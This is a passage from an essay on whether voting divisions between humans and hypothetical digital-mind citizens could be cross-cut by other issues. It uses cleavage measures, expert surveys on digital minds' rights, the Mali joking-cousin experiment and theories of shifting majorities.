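Index = Σp²(kind) + Σp²(vote) − 2Σp²(kind and vote)

For the power-station vote this is 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.325 = 0.375.

Selway objects that this index also depends on the number and size of the groups. His own measure starts from the votes expected if humans and digital citizens were equally likely to be in favour. With 45 per cent of all citizens in favour, 27 humans and 18 digital citizens would be in favour, and 33 and 22 against. Each actual figure differs from the expected one by 12. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected figure and adding the results gives a chi-square of 24.24. For a table with two rows and two columns, Cramér's V is the square root of chi-square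 divided by the number of voters, √(24.24/100), or 0.49. Selway's measure is 1 minus V, or 0.51.

| Voting pattern | Rae–Taylor index | Selway's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every digital citizen in favour, every human against | 0 | 0 |
| 75% of digital citizens and 25% of humans in favour | 0.375 | 0.51 |
| 45% of each in favour | 0.50 | 1 |

The two measures can differ sharply when one group is a small minority. If digital citizens were only 3 per cent of the electorate and both kinds of citizen split as before, the Rae–Taylor index would still be 0.375, but Selway's measure would rise to 0.81, because a difference that involves so few people explains little of how the whole electorate votes. Selway's measure is probably more useful to a politician deciding whether to build a party on the difference, and it fits Posner's finding that group size matters. The digital minority might care more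 about the Rae–Taylor index, since three-quarters of humans would still vote against them.

Selway used surveys to calculate his measure for ethnicity and religion in real countries. The world average is 0.72. Switzerland scores 0.70 because its German and French speakers include many Protestants and many Catholics, while its Italian speakers are nearly all Catholic. Israel has the lowest score, 0.05, because its Arabic speakers are overwhelmingly Muslim and its Hebrew speakers are almost all Jewish. By that standard, a score of 0.51 indicates a fairly deep division. The comparison is loose, though, because people change their minds about power stations more easily than they change religion.

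Some of the measure's assumptions would also fit a mixed electorate poorly. It puts each person in only one group, so an uploaded woman with biological children would count simply as digital. It treats every division as equally salient, although Selway notes that researchers could add weights. It compares only two divisions at a time.

### Four votes at once

With several issues, the natural question is how much of the variation in voters' opinions lies along a single line. If every pair of four issues has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, the share along the best-fitting line is

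(1 + 3r)/4

One dimension accounts for 85 per cent of the variation across four issues if the correlation between them is 0.8, but only 32.5 per cent if it is 0.1. That is not much more than the 25 per cent expected if the issues were unrelated.

The next table shows how much humans and digital citizens would have to differ to produce such correlations. It uses the same 60–40 electorate and assumes that views on different issues are correlated only because the two groups differ. Among humans, for example, views on power stations wouldn't help predict views on hospitals.

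| Share of each kind on its own side of each issue | Correlation between any two issues | Variation on one dimension | Citizens on their own kind's side all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 6% |
| 66% | 0.10 | 32% | 19% |
| 75% | 0.24 | 43% | 32% |
| 95% | 0.80 | 85% | 81% |

I would have guessed that a three-to-one split on every issue was enough to merge them, and it isn't close.

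Fewer than a third of citizens would vote with their own kind on every issue. Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans oppose a local data centre, which would put humans between the second and third rows. Differences in need would merge the issues on their own only if about 95 per cent of each kind took its own side on all of them.

Parties could merge the issues even if the differences were much smaller, by teaching their supporters to adopt the party's position on all of them. But the resulting divide might not separate humans from digital minds. If humans who opposed power stations also came to oppose land taxes out of party loyalty, the divide would run between humans, much as the one between left and right does now, and digital citizens could join either side. Koedam, Binding and Steenbergen (2025), in *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe*, complain that researchers recognise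 several divides between European parties but still usually measure polarisation along only one. Measuring a single dimension would be misleading here, since a legislature could be bitterly polarised along it with humans and digital minds on both sides.

### Which issues might divide both kinds

A cross-cutting issue has to divide humans among themselves and digital citizens among themselves, and matter enough to change votes. Suppose a landless human would gain £800 a year from a land tax but lose £2,000 of hospital care if the money went to digital minds' running time. If one party offers both policies and the human party offers neither, this voter chooses the human party, and the result doesn't reflect the shared interest in a land tax. Somebody must also benefit from campaigning on the issue. The table gives a rough judgement of eight possible issues.

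| Issue | Does it split both kinds? | Would voters care? | Who might organise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and local grid | Yes, if both live in every region | Yes, where bills differ | Mayors, regional parties |
| Wealth and ownership | Yes, if both kinds include owners | Yes | Unions, business groups, existing parties |
| Hardware age and speed | Mainly digital citizens | Those close to obsolescence | Associations of older minds |
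| Provider | Yes, but weakly | Seldom, until one fails | The providers |
| Limits on copying | Digital citizens more than humans | Yes | Established workers, employers |
| National security | Yes | In a crisis | Existing parties |
| Religion and moral values | Humans, and perhaps digital citizens | Yes | Churches, campaign groups |
| Digital minds' rights | Humans more than digital citizens | Possibly | Digital citizens and human allies |

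Regional electricity prices would be a good test of the first. Britain's government considered dividing the country into zones with different wholesale prices, but dropped the idea in 2025. The change would probably have made power cheaper near Scottish wind farms than in southern England, so in a mixed electorate, both human and digital Scots would have had reason to support it. If humans and digital minds were spread evenly across the country, such a vote could cut almost perfectly across the human–digital divide. But digital minds can move to wherever power is cheap. If 80 per cent of them ended up in the north along with 30 per cent of humans, Selway's measure for region and kind would fall to 0.51, no better than the power-station vote.

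Wealth looks more likely to cut across the divide between humans and digital citizens, provided it varies enough within each group. Suppose humans earn £30,000 on average and digital citizens £10,000, and the government proposes to tax incomes above £20,000 and pay everyone a dividend. If all citizens earn their group's average, the tax falls on all 60 humans and no digital citizens. Now suppose the averages stay the same, but half the humans earn £50,000 and half £10,000, while five of the 40 digital citizens earn £45,000 and the rest £5,000. The tax then falls on 30 humans and 5 digital citizens, while the other 30 humans and 35 digital citizens gain. Selway's measure rises from 0 to 0.61.

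Houle, Kenny and Park make the same argument about ethnic groups in *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting*. They argue that inequality between groups encourages people to vote along ethnic lines, especially when there is little inequality within each group. A digital population earning uniform subsistence wages would therefore be more likely to vote as a bloc than one with some millionaires.

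Unions and parties of the left would be the obvious organisers of poor voters of both kinds, though a union has less bargaining power if nobody needs its human members' labour. Both would also need voters to trust candidates of the other kind. *Increasing Intergroup Trust*, by Arriola, Choi and Gichohi, studied a similar problem in Kenya using simulated radio news. It argues that an endorsement across ethnic lines works if the endorser can get their own group to trust the candidate. A human union leader could help a digital candidate this way, but only if human workers already trusted the leader.

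Differences in hardware would matter mostly to digital citizens, though humans would occasionally take a side. A 12-week public consultation would feel like about 230 years to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. Such a mind might want much shorter deadlines, while slow minds and humans would want to keep the existing ones. A party seems unlikely to form over this. Protection for workers whose skills or hardware had gone out of date could attract more support, since some humans and some digital minds would need it.

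Some humans and digital minds could share an interest in the survival of a company that runs digital minds. Its employees, its shareholders and the digital minds it runs would all lose if it went bankrupt. The 67 experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) generally expected companies to lead the creation of digital minds during the first decade. Companies have the money and staff to campaign on this issue, but a company able to organise the digital minds it runs might also be able to control them. Rival blocs of voters loyal to their providers would cut across the human–digital divide, but few people would consider them an improvement on it.

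Limits on copying would split digital citizens according to whether they saw new copies as competitors or as themselves. Humans would have less reason to disagree with one another, apart from employers who wanted cheap labour and people who hoped to copy their own uploaded minds. Established digital workers could organise effectively to defend the limits. After New York capped the number of taxi licences in 1937, licence owners defended the cap for decades because it kept their licences valuable.

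A foreign threat could bring humans and digital citizens together, and disagreements about how to respond would probably divide each group. But a threat could also set them against each other. Caviola and Saad's experts expected the early production of digital minds to be concentrated in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China. In a crisis, voters might suspect digital citizens whose original developers were in the enemy country. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens.

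Religion already has organisations, loyal members and a record of producing parties. An emulation of a devout Catholic would presumably still be a devout Catholic, and could side with human Catholics on church schools even though it needed no school itself. Newly made AIs are harder to predict. Some of the surveyed experts thought that shared training data and design could make many digital minds behave alike, in which case a moral question would divide humans while digital citizens voted together. They also thought some people would reject the existence of digital minds for religious reasons. A church would reinforce the division between humans and digital minds if it taught that machines have no souls, and weaken it if it baptised them.

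### The rights of digital minds themselves

The issue most likely to top the agenda may cut across the divide least. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed researchers in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and considered only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human. For the forecasts below, they asked the researchers to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to describe the world ten years later.

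| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who favour basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who also favour civil rights | 30% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds persistently claim civil rights | 70% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

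"Citizens" here means human adults in countries where digital minds exist. The experts disagreed widely, especially on the last question, where the middle half of answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. About a quarter of participants skipped these questions about public opinion. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

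Suppose the 30 per cent forecast is right and 90 per cent of digital citizens favour an extension of their rights. In the electorate of 100, the proposal wins by 54 votes to 46, with 18 humans and 36 digital citizens in favour. Selway's measure is 0.41, lower than for the power-station vote. The issue splits humans, but it gives digital citizens a strong reason to vote together. They might be less united, since some experts suggested that digital minds may not care about certain rights, or even about being switched off. If only 60 per cent voted in favour, the proposal would lose by 58 to 42 and Selway's measure would rise to 0.70.

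Existing parties might absorb the dispute. Some experts expected the political left to take up the cause of digital minds eventually, but to hesitate at first because it associates them with the technology industry. Digital citizens could then vote almost unanimously for a party that also had many human members, as Black Americans have done with the Democratic Party since the 1960s. If the other party consisted of the 46 opponents in the 54–46 vote, it would be 91 per cent human, since 42 of them are human.

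Caviola and Saad count the right to vote among civil rights, and only a tenth of the experts who answered expected most citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds within the decade. A state that enfranchised digital minds that early might have done so against the wishes of most humans, for instance through a court ruling. Its first major political issue could then be whether to take the vote away again, and that dispute would reinforce the division between humans and digital minds more than almost any other. A state that waited until most humans approved would start with more human allies for its digital citizens.

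### Joking cousins in Mali

All these candidates rest on the hope that people with ties across a divide will be less inclined to vote along it. Thad Dunning and Lauren Harrison tested this in Mali, where ethnicity poorly predicted how people voted. They suspected this was partly because of *cousinage*, or joking cousinship, an old system of alliances between families with particular surnames. When a Keita meets a Coulibaly, the two may exchange standard jokes even if they are strangers. The Keita are Malinké and the Coulibaly are Bambara, so the alliance crosses an ethnic line.

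*Natural and Field Experiments* (Dunning 2008) describes how the researchers filmed actors giving a typical campaign speech and showed the videos to people across Bamako, the capital. Everyone heard the same speech, but the researchers randomly varied the politician's surname. The name belonged either to the viewer's own ethnic group or to another, and either to a joking cousin or not. One further group heard no surname, and another heard their own. Viewers then judged the speech and the politician, and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him.

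In *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting*, Dunning and Harrison (2009) report that shared ethnicity and cousinage both made a politician's promises more credible. They argue that neither became the dominant basis for voting because the two ties cut across each other. This is unusually direct evidence for the theory, since random assignment rules out the possibility that people with more cousins were already more tolerant.

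The experiment still has limits. The sample was not random and included too few women, and judging a filmed speech is easier than casting a vote that affects one's life. In early trials, viewers identified the politician's ethnicity correctly 75 per cent of the time but often misjudged whether he was a cousin, so the researchers concentrated on well-known alliances for the main experiment. That made the effect easier to test, but cousinage may matter less in real campaigns, where voters would miss many of the ties.

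*King Makers*, a study of local leaders and ethnic politics in Africa, offers another explanation for countries like Mali: politicians who can win votes through influential local leaders have less need to appeal to ethnicity. It cites an index in which ethnicity predicts under 20 per cent of vote choice in Mali, Senegal and Botswana, but over a third in Benin, Kenya and Zambia. The Zambian figure is a reason for caution about Posner's study, because although Chewas and Tumbukas may be allies in Zambia, ethnicity still matters a good deal in elections there.

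Cousinage did not keep Mali peaceful either. A rebellion and a coup in 2012 began a long war, and in 2019 gunmen killed more than 150 Fulani villagers at Ogossagou. These joking relationships may help voters trust a politician from another group and still be too weak to hold a state together.

An uploaded Keita would presumably still be a joking cousin to every Coulibaly. A newly made digital mind would have no such ties unless a family gave it a surname and other people honoured the alliance. Cousinage took centuries to become familiar enough for strangers to joke about, so humans and digital minds could not count on having an equivalent by the first election in which both vote.

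### Civil war and shifting majorities

Studies of civil war compare many more countries but can't randomise anything. In *Cross-cuttingness, cleavage structures and civil war onset*, Selway (2011) argues that earlier research was inconclusive because it considered one division at a time, such as ethnicity or religion. In a 2012 follow-up, Joshua Gubler and Selway estimated that civil war is on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. At that ratio, a country with a 1.2 per cent annual chance of civil war would have a 0.1 per cent chance if its divisions cross-cut.

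There are reasons to doubt the size of that estimate. Surveys are scarcest where conflict is worst, and Selway's data on social divisions cover only 37 of the 61 countries in which a civil or ethnic war began between 1946 and 2008. Many of those wars began before the surveys, and war drives people out of mixed towns and ruins some groups more than others, so reinforcing divisions may partly be a result of war. A country can also avoid civil war while its legislators quarrel constantly. Selway's finding on economic growth is closer to ordinary politics. He finds that having more ethnic groups has no significant effect on growth where ethnicity and religion strongly cross-cut.

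Nicholas Miller explained in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) why shifting majorities might stabilise a democracy. Suppose the electorate of 100 has to divide £100 million among three groups: 35 human workers, 35 digital workers and 30 owners, of whom 25 are human and 5 digital. Any two groups form a majority. The two groups of workers might agree to take £50 million each and leave the owners nothing. The owners can then offer the digital workers £60 million and keep £40 million, and the human workers can respond by offering the owners an even split. The group left out can always offer one of the winners more, so any division of the money can be overturned.

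Many theorists regarded such cycles as a defect, because the result may depend on who sets the order of the votes. Miller thought they were an advantage because, as Dahl argued, today's losers can hope to win later. If all 60 humans stayed loyal to one another, they could take the whole £100 million every time. That outcome would be stable, but the 40 digital citizens would have little reason to accept it.

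Miller's reasoning applies better to an annual budget than to a power station, which may not get funded unless policy is expected to stay predictable for decades. It also depends on losers being able to recover. A group that loses a subsidy can try again after the next election, but a digital citizen deleted with the majority's approval or a patient who dies after the local hospital closes cannot. Even when a loss is reversible, a very fast mind could find it hard to wait until the next election.
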